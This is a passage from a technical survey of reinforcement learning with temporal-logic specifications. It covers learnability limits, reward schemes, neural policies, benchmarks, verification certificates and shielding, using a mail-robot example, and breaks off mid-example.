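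Until a door opens, the robot's experience is the same in both buildings. The probability that a door opens within N pushes is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.0001, a door opens within 10,000 pushes about 63 per cent of the time, and the robot needs about 30,000 pushes for a 95 per cent chance of opening one.

Yang and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Any sequence of pushes that ends in the lab in building A would end in the storeroom in building B, so a policy's success probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1. If ε is below one half, no policy is near-optimal in both. An algorithm that has not seen a door open can only guess, and in at least one of the buildings its guess is wrong at least half the time. Its failure probability there is at least (1 − p)^N / 2. Keeping this below δ requires

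N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, that is about 23,000 pushes when p = 0.0001 and 2.3 million when p = 0.000001. Since p can always be smaller, no N is enough for every building. A better simulator would not help, because the proof also covers algorithms that can sample any action in any state.

A similar pair of environments exists for every formula that is not finitary. For the patrol formula, let the robot choose between two routes on each round. One leads into the stairwell with probability p. The other leads with probability p into a separate wing with no stairs, where the robot can patrol forever. Otherwise the round ends normally. The second building has the routes swapped, and the robot cannot tell from completed rounds which building it is in.

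Finitary formulas are learnable because the problem has a fixed horizon. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for satisfying the formula, it can use an existing PAC algorithm for fixed-length episodes on the product MDP.

Alur and colleagues independently published a weaker result in the same year, showing that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications. Their proof gives one safety formula that agents cannot learn. Yang and colleagues treat each formula separately, so they can identify exactly which ones are learnable.

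Discounted rewards do not have this problem. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, explain that a small change in the transition probabilities changes a discounted value only slightly but can change a satisfaction probability completely. For example, a robot that never slips satisfies G ¬s with probability 1, but if it slips even once in a billion steps, that probability drops to 0.

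Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, combining five reward schemes with three learning methods. In an environment like the two-door corridor, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how often each algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the best. The number of samples needed for a 90 per cent success rate rose steeply as p fell. The theorem already implies this for the corridor, so their second test, on a grid with traps and cells where the agent tends to get stuck, is more informative. The number of samples depended on the transition probabilities there too.

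### Changing the objective

One way around the theorem is to set a deadline. "Visit both rooms within 100 steps and stay out of the stairwell for 1,000" is finitary and therefore learnable. Plain LTL needs a separate term for each step of such a formula, so researchers have designed shorter notations with time limits. But the formula no longer covers what happens after step 1,000, and longer horizons can require many more trials. The bound that Yang and colleagues use contains terms in the third and fourth powers of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by between 8 and 16, without counting any growth in the automaton.

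Another way is to discount the logic itself. In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, each "always", "eventually" and "until" expires with a fixed probability at every step. A trace's score is the probability that it satisfies the formula before the operators expire. With an expiry probability of 0.01, a robot that reaches the lab at step 10 scores 0.90 on "eventually reach the lab", and one that arrives at step 300 scores 0.05. Both score 1 under ordinary LTL. For "never enter the stairwell", a robot that enters it at step 300 scores 0.95, because the requirement has probably expired by then.

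This change of meaning helps when every trip carries some risk of ending up in the stairwell. All policies then score 0 under the original patrol formula, but a careful robot still scores higher than a reckless one under the discounted stairwell clause.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a general condition that covers such objectives. They treat an objective as a function that assigns a score to each infinite trace. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two traces with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the discounted returns of two traces that agree for the first 917 steps differ by at most 0.01. The formula F l is not uniformly continuous. A trace that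 never visits the lab scores 0, but any finite prefix of it can be extended to a trace that visits the lab and scores 1.

Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. The proof cuts off each run at step H, treats the whole history as the agent's state, and gives a single reward at the end. If a program can compute the score of a trace to any accuracy, it can also compute H, so the learning algorithm can be run. "Learnable" means only that some finite number of samples is enough. For the mail robot's 12 product states and four actions, a horizon of 917 steps gives more than 10¹⁵⁴¹ possible histories. Algorithms designed for discounted rewards need far fewer samples.

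The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The paper's counterexample gives 0 to the sequence abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a keep getting longer, and 1 to every other sequence. This objective is not continuous, but any policy with finite memory in a finite environment scores 1, so there is nothing to learn. Yang and colleagues know of no objective in practical use that is learnable for a similar reason.

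They show that the condition holds for simple reward machines, for geometric LTL and for the reward scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, which uses two discount factors. Although that scheme is meant for LTL formulas, the result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because it applies only to fixed discount factors. The agent can learn the best policy for those factors from a bounded number of samples, but that policy may still violate the formula. The difficulty returns when the designer has to choose factors close enough to 1.

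### Knowing something about the environment

The robot can also solve the two-door problem if it knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.0001. With 30,000 pushes, it will then find the answer at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever the true p. Similarly, if a robot takes a route 30,000 times without slipping, it can be 95 per cent confident that a slip there is impossible.

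These guarantees require knowing this minimum probability, and they can take a very large number of samples. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2014 algorithm that relies on such a minimum needs an astronomical number even on toy examples.

The designer may instead know the graph of possible transitions but not their probabilities. In the two-door corridor, a floor plan would show which door to take without any trials. In general, though, knowing the graph does not bound the number of samples in advance. Suppose each door can lead to either room, and the red door leads to the lab nine times out of ten in one building and one time out of ten in the other. Both buildings have the same graph, so the robot must still try the doors to tell them apart, which means waiting for jammed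 doors to open.

The graph does provide a way to tell when to stop. Typical algorithms estimate an interval for each transition probability, compute a lower and an upper bound on the best satisfaction probability, and collect more data until the two bounds are close. Kueffner and colleagues found an error in most of them. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but these algorithms compute a new interval after each batch and stop when the result is narrow enough. The true value may therefore lie outside the final interval far more than 5 per cent of the time. Kueffner and colleagues instead use intervals that are valid at all sample sizes at once. Their software needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best.

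They include the algorithm of Perez and colleagues in this criticism, but the objection seems weaker there because that algorithm fixes the number of samples for each state and action in advance and then stops updating the estimate.

### Recurrence time and optimism

Perez and colleagues replace the minimum probability with a measure of how quickly runs settle. Under a fixed policy, the ε-recurrence time T is the smallest number of steps that gives a run probability at least 1 − ε of visiting, at least twice, every state of the end component where it settles. A robot that patrols without slipping needs two rounds, or about eight steps. For an MDP, T is the largest value over all policies that depend only on the current product state. In the two-door corridor, T grows as p shrinks.

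Given T, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Build a model of the product MDP. If the agent has sampled a state and action k times, use the observed frequencies. If not, pretend that the action leads to an imaginary state where the agent satisfies the formula.
2. Compute the best policy in this model.
3. Run the policy for T steps from the start and add the new samples to the model.
4. Stop if, within T steps, the policy can reach only states whose actions all have k samples. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

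The false optimism in step 1 makes the agent explore. The model never underestimates the best satisfaction probability by much, so a poor policy can look good only if it is likely to reach an unexplored state-action pair. Running that policy produces new samples. Since each pair needs only k samples, the agent cannot keep following poor policies for long.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a policy within 6ε of the best. Its current policy is more than 9ε worse than the best for at most on the order of |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This bound is polynomial, but it does not contradict the impossibility theorem because T depends on the transition probabilities.

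If the designer knows the minimum probability p_min but not T, Perez and colleagues offer the bound

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

For five states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this gives a single-run length T of about 3 million steps. The formula assumes that the agent has to pass through all the states in one particular order and that each move has the lowest possible probability, so one attempt succeeds with probability 0.1⁵. With two actions and δ = 0.1, the full sample bound for this T is about 9 × 10²⁵ steps, which would take a simulator almost 3 billion years at a billion steps per second.

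The actual recurrence time T can be much shorter than the bound. In one of their experiments, an agent had to keep visiting two cells of a small grid while avoiding a trap. The product had 12 states and the smallest transition probability was 0.2, so the formula gives a bound of about 22 billion steps, whereas the true T was 19.

Even with the true T, the theoretical guarantee requires about 71 million samples for each state and action when ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, and it ensures only a satisfaction probability within 0.3 of the best. The run took about 40 minutes, and every policy the researchers saw the algorithm return was optimal. In a second test, much smaller values of k were usually enough.

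Other researchers use different measures of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026, discussed below) mentions expected conditional distance as an alternative to recurrence time, and *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) applies that measure to turn-based games. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives sample bounds for recurrence objectives with constraints, assuming the agent can sample any action in any state.

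### Regret

A PAC guarantee applies to the policy at the end of training, while regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best policy during training. If v* is the best satisfaction probability and v_k is that of the policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is the sum of v* − v_k over those episodes. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) gives the first algorithm for LTL whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. "Regret-free" here means that the average regret per episode tends to zero.

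The algorithm needs a known minimum transition probability, which it uses to learn the graph of possible transitions. It then finds the accepting end components in the graph, and the task becomes reaching one of them without getting trapped elsewhere.

In each episode, the agent follows the best policy for the most favourable environment consistent with its data. If it gets trapped, it returns to the start and tries again, until it succeeds or reaches a deadline. The deadline is necessary because an agent following a bad policy might wander forever. Majumdar and colleagues prove that the number of episodes that miss their deadline and the total regret both grow roughly as √K. Halving the average loss therefore takes about four times as many episodes.

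Their bound on the deadlines contains the same p_min^|S| as the bound on T. For five states, p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, it allows an episode to last over 30 million steps by episode 10,000. With two actions and deadlines that long, the regret bound stays above the trivial limit of 1 per episode until after 10¹⁴ episodes. The algorithm computes its deadlines as it runs, and these may be far shorter. In a grid where the agent had to reach a goal and avoid bad cells, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than that of Perez and colleagues.

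Low average regret doesn't make any particular episode safe. An agent that used a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and an optimal policy in all the others, would have a regret of at most √K after K episodes but would never stop making mistakes.

### Guessing the missing number

If the minimum transition probability is unknown, the agent can guess it and keep lowering the guess. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) does this for the objective of reaching a set of goal states. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2^k. It also sets the tolerance and the failure probability to 1/2^k, then collects enough data for a PAC guarantee that holds if the assumption is correct.

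Early guarantees may not hold because the guess is too high. In the two-door corridor with p = 0.0001, the guess first becomes valid at stage 14. The tolerance also shrinks and eventually falls below the gap between the best policy and the next best. This gap is positive because a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone. From then on, any policy within the tolerance is optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the algorithm produces only optimal policies after some stage.

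The agent cannot tell when it has reached that stage. The same is true of the algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, which raises a discount factor instead of lowering a guess about the environment. One advantage of using the environment's own properties is that someone who knew them could calculate the stage. In the worst case, it comes very late. For five states, two actions and probabilities in multiples of one tenth, the general lower bound on the gap is about 10⁻²⁹, and the tolerance does not get that small until stage 97. The number of runs needed per stage grows exponentially with k.

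Palasamudram and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm modified to use fewer samples on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each. The policy's success probability usually settled at its final value by stage 2. On one benchmark, a version of the dining philosophers problem, the algorithm's bounds on the best success probability only began to converge around stage 16, so the agent found an optimal policy long before it had evidence that the policy was optimal. Some of the benchmarks are easy, however, including one where the best success probability is 0 and every policy is therefore optimal from the start.

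An algorithm for reaching goals also yields one for LTL, because once the agent knows the graph of the product, satisfying an LTL formula reduces to reaching an accepting end component.

### Does the impossibility matter in practice?

Yang and colleagues consider the lack of a guarantee unacceptable in applications where people need strong assurances about a system's behaviour, such as traffic control, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Rare events matter most in these applications, and an agent is least likely to see them in training.

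However, the theorem covers the worst case over all environments, and engineers usually know something about theirs. Perez and colleagues argue that the numbers of states and actions may not fully capture how complex an environment is. If the bound may also depend on how fast the environment settles down, learning becomes possible again. In experiments, too, agents often find optimal policies with far less data than the theory requires. But the algorithms that come with guarantees have settings that are hard to choose, and Shao objects that existing methods need so many samples that they are impractical or intractable to use.

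No real robot runs forever, so a designer could reasonably settle for an objective that covers a long but finite life. The theorem then no longer applies, but rare slips are still hard to rule out by testing. If a robot makes N test trips without slipping, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a slip is below about 3/N per trip. The designer would therefore need about 3 million test trips without a slip to show that a robot has at most a 1 per cent chance of slipping during 10,000 trips. For a fleet of 100 such robots, with the same limit for the whole fleet, the number would be about 300 million. Knowledge of the building can reduce these numbers, for example if the floor plan shows that the route never passes the stairs.

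## What guarantees survive when the policy is a neural network?

Most of the learning guarantees so far apply to agents that keep a separate table entry for each state and action. A robot that steers by camera has too many states for a table. It uses a neural network instead, a function with many adjustable weights that computes an action or a value estimate from the observation. Researchers call this function approximation.

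The effect of using a neural network depends on what the guarantee covers. A theorem may establish that the objective is correct, so that any policy with the highest return also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. It may instead establish that learning converges to such a policy, or that the policy training produces satisfies the formula.

The guarantee that the objective is correct mostly survives, because it depends on the rewards and the environment, not on how the agent stores its policy. If the rewards rank the long route above the one past the stairs, they do so whether the policy is a table or a network. However, the network may be unable to represent the best policy. Many of the proofs also assume a finite MDP, where some gap separates the best satisfaction probability from the next best. With continuous states that gap can shrink to zero, so work on deep methods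 often has to assume that one exists.

The usual convergence proofs no longer apply. The proof for Q-learning requires that the agent update every table entry again and again, and that each update change only that entry. In a network, all states share the same weights, so an update after a step in the corridor also shifts the estimates for the lab and the top of the stairs. These shifts can make the estimates oscillate or grow without limit.

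Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that methods for LTL may guarantee that the *optimal* policy maximises the satisfaction probability, but a trained policy may not be optimal. Outside finite state and action spaces, no theorem gives a trained policy's satisfaction probability. Inspecting the weights doesn't help much. Manganaris and colleagues describe learned robot policies as hard to interpret, unreliable in situations unlike their training, and vulnerable to inputs chosen to mislead them. Checking whether such a policy satisfies its formula requires testing or a separate proof.

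### How a network reads a formula

If the formula never changes, the network can take the automaton state as input along with the observation, as in the product MDP. A robot that must follow new formulas without retraining needs a description of the formula as input, and the methods differ mainly in what this description contains.

LTL2Action (2021) uses formula progression, which rewrites the formula after every step so that it covers only what remains to be done. Suppose the task is F(m ∧ F l) ∧ G ¬s, "visit the mailroom, then the lab, and never enter the stairwell". The formula stays the same while the robot is in the corridor. It becomes F l ∧ G ¬s once the robot enters the mailroom, or "false" if the robot enters the stairwell. A graph neural network turns the current formula into a list of numbers that the policy takes as input.

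Progression suits tasks that end. The patrol formula GF m ∧ GF l ∧ G ¬s stays equivalent to itself after every step outside the stairwell, because the robot must still visit both rooms infinitely often. The rewritten formula therefore does not record which room the robot visited last.

RAD-embeddings (2024) represents each task as a combination of finite automata. Before the agent learns to act, a separate network learns to encode these combinations as lists of numbers, or embeddings. The policy then receives the embedding of the current task.

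Other methods extract subgoals from the automaton. For the patrol, the sequence is "reach the mailroom while avoiding the stairwell", then "reach the lab while avoiding the stairwell", and so on. GCRL-LTL (2023) searches the automaton for a promising path and follows its subgoals. DeepLTL (2025) gives the policy an embedding of the whole sequence, so the policy can take later subgoals into account. GenZ-LTL (2025) gives the policy only the current subgoal and treats avoidance as a hard constraint.

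### Performance on unseen formulas

Guo and colleagues compared all five methods on SpecRLBench, their benchmark from April 2026. Its 19 environment variants include a grid of letters, a robot arm and the Zone environment, where a robot drives among coloured regions whose positions change in every episode. They trained each method five times, with a different random seed and 15 million steps each time, and ran every trained policy 100 times. The unseen formulas were mostly longer than those in training. The endless patrol tasks were like the mail robot's, with two regions to keep visiting and two to avoid.

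These are the results in the Zone environment, where an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps:

| Method | Success, familiar kinds of formula | Success, unseen formulas | Violations, unseen formulas | Violations, endless patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.40 | not tested |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.15 | not tested |
| DeepLTL | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
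| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Two features of GenZ-LTL probably explain its lead. First, its policy is given one subgoal at a time. A long new formula produces an automaton or a subgoal sequence unlike any in training, but each subgoal is still similar to those in training, so the policy rarely receives an unfamiliar input. Second, GenZ-LTL treats avoiding forbidden regions as a hard constraint. GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL use a threshold to help avoid them, and Guo and colleagues note that the right threshold can vary from one formula to the next.

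Both features seem to matter. DeepLTL failed on 29 per cent of the runs with unseen formulas, with the robot entering a forbidden region in 13 per cent and running out of time in 16 per cent. With GenZ-LTL, the robot entered a forbidden region in 1 per cent and ran out of time in 3 per cent. However, the benchmark does not test the two features separately, and it comes from the four researchers who developed GenZ-LTL, so an independent comparison would be useful.

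Looking at one subgoal at a time should also lead to longer solutions, because the quickest way to finish one subgoal can lengthen the rest of the journey, as with the subtask policies for reward machines. On the letter grid, where Guo and colleagues could compute the shortest solutions, every method took more steps than necessary.

Success rates were lower with a four-legged robot than with a simple wheeled one, with camera images than with laser readings, and with moving regions than with fixed ones. Groups of robots whose policies had each been trained alone were also tested on joint tasks. When the robots had to be in the same region at the same time, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 69 per cent of runs and DeepLTL in 51 per cent. These tests ignored collisions between robots.

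A violation rate of 4 per cent is low only for runs of this length. If every 1,000 steps carry the same risk, 34 per cent of robots will have entered a forbidden region after 10,000 steps. The satisfaction probability on an infinite run is 0, as with the risky trips to the lab.

### Why agents ignore a formula

Designers often want an agent to satisfy a formula and also to do well on an ordinary reward, such as low energy use. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, define the goal as the highest expected reward among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability. They turn this into a single objective,

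R(π) + λV(π),

where R(π) is the expected reward of policy π, V(π) is a value that stands in for its satisfaction probability, and λ is a fixed weight.

The scalarisation fallacy is not a problem here because the constraint requires the highest possible V, which a large enough weight λ can ensure. A limit on cost, by contrast, may require the agent to mix two behaviours in exact proportion. Shah and colleagues prove that λ is large enough if it exceeds (R_max − R_min)/(ε(1 − γ)), where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step and ε is the gap in V between the best policies and the rest. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this threshold is 1,000. In practice, ε is usually unknown, so λ is chosen by trial and error.

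Even when the objective is correct, the agent may learn to ignore the formula. In one test environment, a simulated agent moves on a plane where it must repeatedly visit red, yellow and green regions and never enter the blue one. Small purple regions scattered around the plane give an ordinary reward. The agent soon finds a purple region by chance, but it gets no reward from the formula until it has visited all three required colours without touching blue. Until it completes such a round, the formula reward is always 0, so increasing its weight λ has no effect. The agent learns to collect purple regions and gets stuck doing that.

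Part of the difficulty is that the formula's rare rewards arrive late, so ordinary discounting would shrink them further. Eventual discounting, which Voloshin and colleagues introduced in 2023, discounts per visit to an accepting state instead of per time step. The first visit is worth γ, the second γ², and so on, however much time passes between them. This is close to the 2019 scheme with two discount factors, if the factor between accepting states is set to exactly 1. The agent still has to complete a whole round before it receives any reward.

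Cycle experience replay, or CyclER, also rewards partial progress. Before training, a program lists all the shortest paths through the automaton from the start to an accepting state, and from one accepting state to the next. Each transition the agent takes on a path of n transitions earns 1/n. Suppose the agent visits red and then green before the episode ends. It earns 2/3 on the path "red, green, yellow" for making two of three transitions, 1/2 on "red, then yellow and green at once" for making one of two, and nothing on "all three at once". After the episode, CyclER uses the path with the highest total, so the designer does not need to know which paths are physically possible. Each transition earns reward only once per round, which prevents the agent from shuttling back and forth like the boat in the simulated race.

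Shah and colleagues compared CyclER with LCER, an earlier method that uses eventual discounting without rewards for partial progress. In the coloured plane, LCER agents never reached an accepting state and collected an average ordinary reward of 103, while CyclER agents averaged 2.0 rounds and a reward of 45. In two harder simulations, CyclER agents averaged 1.8 and 2.6 rounds, and LCER agents completed none. Without the ordinary reward, LCER agents still averaged only 0.8 rounds in the coloured plane, and 0.0 and 0.6 in the harder simulations. Sparse feedback is therefore a problem even when the formula is the only objective.

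The weight λ also had a threshold in the coloured plane. CyclER agents completed no rounds with λ at 100 or 200 and about two with λ at 300 or 400, while the ordinary reward fell from about 70 to 35. The CyclER theorem shows that the objective remains approximately correct under certain assumptions, but it does not guarantee that training will find a satisfying policy. Completing two rounds is weak evidence that a policy satisfies a formula that requires infinitely many.

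CyclER needs the automaton, which can be very large, but the learned predictor of Brozovich and colleagues does not. On a patrol task for a simulated four-legged robot, their method reached an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 for CyclER and 0.057 for LCER, although it learned more slowly at first. A linear classifier recovered the true automaton state from the predictor's internal features more than 99 per cent of the time. Their theorem assumes an accurate predictor. Experiments must again test whether training produces one and whether the agent then finds an optimal policy.

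### Learning from a simulator's gradients

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the simulator as a black box. The agent tries an action, sees what happens and adjusts. A differentiable simulator also calculates how a small change in the action would have changed the outcome, and the agent uses this to choose the direction of its adjustment. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) applies differentiable simulation to learning from LTL specifications.

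Learning is difficult when a specification's truth value changes abruptly. In one example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes at a constant rate. It must stop in one of two parking areas, 10–20 or 30–40 metres ahead, without entering the grass between them. Within the range of braking rates considered, the probability of satisfying the specification is 1 if the car slows by 2.5 to 5 metres per second every second, and 0 otherwise. At almost every braking rate, a small change leaves this probability the same, so the agent can't tell whether to brake harder or more gently.

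They replace the jump with a soft label. A proposition of the form g(s) > 0, where g is a real-valued signal, counts as true with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g(s))). For "the robot is less than a metre from the lab", g is 1 minus the distance in metres. The proposition is true with probability 0.55 at 0.8 metres and 0.38 at 1.5 metres. The program now stores a probability for each automaton state instead of a single state, and the reward depends smoothly on these probabilities.

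Soft labels affect the correctness of the objective. Bozkurt and colleagues acknowledge that LTL requires the probability to be exactly 0 or 1 beyond some threshold, and rely on the computer's rounding to get these values. Rounding takes effect only when the signal is large in magnitude. A signal of −9.2 for the stairwell still gives a probability of 0.0001, and after 10,000 such steps the automaton would be in its "violated" state with probability 0.63, even if the robot had never been near the stairs. The designer has to scale the signals to prevent this.

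The experiments compared two algorithms that use the simulator's gradients with two standard ones that do not, PPO and SAC. In one task, a cart had to keep its speed within limits, repeatedly return to the middle of its track, and move the tip of a pole to two heights in order. The automaton had three states with 64 transitions each, and only one transition led to a reward. The return estimates the probability of satisfying the specification, and the gradient-based algorithms raised it above 0.8 within 20 million steps. SAC had learned nothing useful after 100 million steps in any of its five training runs, and PPO failed in one of five. On a two-legged "cheetah", the gradient-based algorithms exceeded 0.9, while PPO settled on a worse policy and SAC got stuck.

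When the formula only required the robot to reach a certain speed or height once, all four algorithms scored above 0.9, so the difficulty came from the longer formulas, not from controlling the robots. Soft labels alone did not help, since PPO and SAC did equally well with soft and ordinary rewards. The gain came from the gradients and depends on a simulator that computes them quickly and accurately.

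### Testing a finished policy

One can freeze a policy's weights and run it many times, no matter how it was trained. If 500 independent runs produce no violation, the 3/N rule used for the robot's test trips gives 95 per cent confidence that the true violation rate is below about 0.6 per cent per run.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the policy works, so it applies to a network of any size. But it covers only the environment and run length tested. If the risk stays constant, a violation rate of 0.6 per cent per 1,000-step episode would still mean a 45 per cent chance of at least one violation in 100,000 steps. A test in a simulator with fixed obstacles does not bound the violation rate when obstacles move. No finite run can confirm success on the endless tasks, so Guo and colleagues count visits to accepting states instead.

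Each figure in SpecRLBench combines 500 runs from five different policies, with 100 runs per policy. If none of the 500 runs contains a violation, the bound of 0.6 per cent applies to the average violation rate of the five policies, while the bound for any single policy is about 3 per cent. A policy that violates its formula in 2 per cent of runs would have a 13 per cent chance of completing 100 runs without a violation. Because of rounding, GenZ-LTL's reported violation rate of 0.00 on the robot arm's patrol tasks is also compatible with two violations in 500 runs, which would raise the upper bound on the average to about 1.3 per cent.

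Another method, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification, uses a program to search for starting positions or disturbances that make the policy violate its formula. This finds rare failures faster than random runs, but a search that finds nothing gives no bound on the violation rate.

### Proving that a policy satisfies its formula

In a small finite environment with known transition probabilities, a neural network policy is no harder to verify than a tabular one. Running the network on every product state gives a table of its chosen actions, which a model checker can use to calculate the exact satisfaction probability. This becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Dividing the range of each joint of a seven-joint arm into 100 positions gives 10¹⁴ combinations, before counting speeds or automaton states.

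A supermartingale certificate avoids listing the states. It is a function W that assigns a non-negative number to every product state. At every non-accepting state, the expected value of W after the next step must be lower than its current value by at least some fixed ε > 0. A non-negative quantity cannot keep falling by ε on average forever, so the robot reaches an accepting state with probability 1. W may rise again at accepting states, but the same argument then applies again, so the robot visits accepting states infinitely often with probability 1.

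The same condition covers safety. The robot can never reach an accepting state from the "violated" state, so W would have to fall forever, which is impossible. Therefore, no certificate exists if the robot can enter the stairwell.

To verify a certificate, one needs a set of states that contains every starting state and that the robot never leaves under its policy, and one must check the condition on W at every state in that set. For formulas beyond simple recurrence, the condition generalises to pairs of sets (A, B), where a run that visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often. W must decrease from states in A but not B, must not increase from states in neither set, and may change in any way from states in B.

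Abate and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has infinitely many states. A number x starts at 100, and every step halves it and adds a random disturbance of at most 0.1 in either direction. The number must settle between −1 and 1 without first falling below −1. Since 100 halved seven times is about 0.8 and the disturbances can add at most 0.2 in total, x is between −1 and 1 within seven steps. A countdown based on the remaining steps is therefore a valid certificate for every sequence of disturbances.

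*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) introduced the first certificates of this kind for all omega-regular properties. It uses logical and numerical solvers to search for the function, the set of reachable states, and, if necessary, the policy. These certificates apply only to formulas that hold with probability 1.

A year later, *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to formulas that hold with probability at least p. It uses one function to bound the probability of ever leaving a safe region, and another to show that the system keeps returning to accepting states as long as it stays in that region.

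Their running example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3. Each step adds a random number between −2 and 1, so the walk tends to drift downwards, but if it ever passes 100 it stops there for good. The formula requires it to be at or below 0 infinitely often. Take V(x) = x − 100 as the safety function, which is negative in the safe region. It starts at −97 or lower, falls by 0.5 per step on average, and its change per step varies within a range of length 3. Their theorem bounds the probability of leaving the safe region by

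exp(8 × (−97) × 0.5 / 3²) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

Solvers can find such functions automatically, but only if polynomials describe both the system and the controller. A neural network with thousands of weights is a very different kind of controller. Henzinger and colleagues tested a prototype on several random walks.

Abate and colleagues propose getting the certificate from reinforcement learning itself. Many algorithms already estimate V(s), the expected discounted return from each state under the current policy. If the agent earns 1 in every accepting state, then V rises as the next accepting state approaches. They prove that

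W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(s)

is a valid certificate for a recurrence formula, provided that the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the expected time to the next accepting state is bounded. A further construction handles all other omega-regular properties.

The mail robot's patrol is an example, with γ = 0.9, four steps per round and a reward of 1 each time the robot reaches the lab. V is 2.12 just after the robot leaves the lab and rises to 2.36, 2.62 and 2.91 over the next three steps. W is 10 minus V, so it falls from 7.88 to 7.64, 7.38 and 7.09, then returns to 7.88 when the next round starts.

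A certificate that passes the check is valid no matter how it was found, so a learning algorithm with no guarantees can supply the candidate. A bad candidate fails the check and cannot lead to a false proof. But a slightly inaccurate value estimate can also fail, even if the policy is fine. In the four-step patrol, W falls by at least 0.23 per step, so the check would still pass with errors of up to 0.1. With γ = 0.99 and a round of 400 steps, the smallest fall is about 0.0002, so a neural network would have to estimate V very precisely across the whole building.

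Abate and colleagues have not yet tested their certificates with neural networks or in continuous spaces, and leave both to future work. Their experiments used a slippery grid of 20 by 20 cells and eight formulas, including a patrol with forbidden cells. The largest automaton had seven states, which gives at most 2,800 product states. For each formula, they compared a policy that satisfies it with probability 1 to one that does not. They calculated the value functions exactly from the known transition probabilities. All eight satisfying policies produced valid certificates, and the other eight failed the check, including one that satisfied the patrol formula with probability 0.83. Others have trained neural certificates for simpler properties, such as reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles, but as of May 2026 Abate and colleagues knew of no method that learns certificates from data for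 omega-regular properties in general.

Every method of this kind also needs a model of the dynamics, because the check involves the expected value of W after the next step. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without one. The designer can use the simulator's equations or estimate the probabilities from data, but the certificate applies only to that model. If the model leaves out a rare slip into the stairwell, the patrol can have a valid certificate for satisfying its specification with probability 1 while the true probability in the building is 0.

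## Can an agent obey its specification while it is still exploring?

A certificate applies to a policy after training. During training, the agent tries actions whose effects it does not know, and some of them may violate the formula. The learning bounds for constrained MDPs limit only the total excess cost over all training episodes, so they do not rule out a robot falling down the stairs in the first one.

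Suppose the mail robot finds an unmarked door. In building A the door is the only way to the lab, while in building B it opens onto the stairwell. The robot's observations from the corridor are the same in both buildings. It fails to reach the lab in A if it never goes through the door, and it violates G ¬s in B if it does. No learning algorithm can avoid both failures, because the robot can only tell the buildings apart by going through the door, which already violates the specification in B. An agent that must be safe from its first step therefore needs knowledge that it did not get by trial and error.

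This knowledge can take several forms. A floor plan is a partial model because it shows which moves are possible. If engineers have a safe but slow policy, the agent can start from it and make only changes that don't increase a measure of danger. Some machines have a safe backup action, such as braking, but it helps only if there is still time to brake. A simulator lets the agent make its worst mistakes without hurting anyone, but what it learns is only as good as the simulator's match to the real building.

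### Computing a shield

A shield uses a model to block dangerous actions before the agent takes them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). The construction has four steps:

1. Write the requirement as an LTL safety formula and translate it into an automaton that detects violations.
2. Build an abstraction of the environment that keeps only what matters for this formula. For G ¬s, the robot's location matters and the letters it carries do not.
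3. Combine the two and treat the result as a game. The robot chooses an action, and an opponent chooses which of the possible outcomes occurs. Solving the game gives the set of states from which the robot can avoid a violation forever, whatever the opponent does.
4. While the agent learns, block every action that could take it out of this set.

Suppose the building has two routes from the corridor to the lab, a long back passage and a ramp that leads to the top of the stairs. The abstraction has seven locations:

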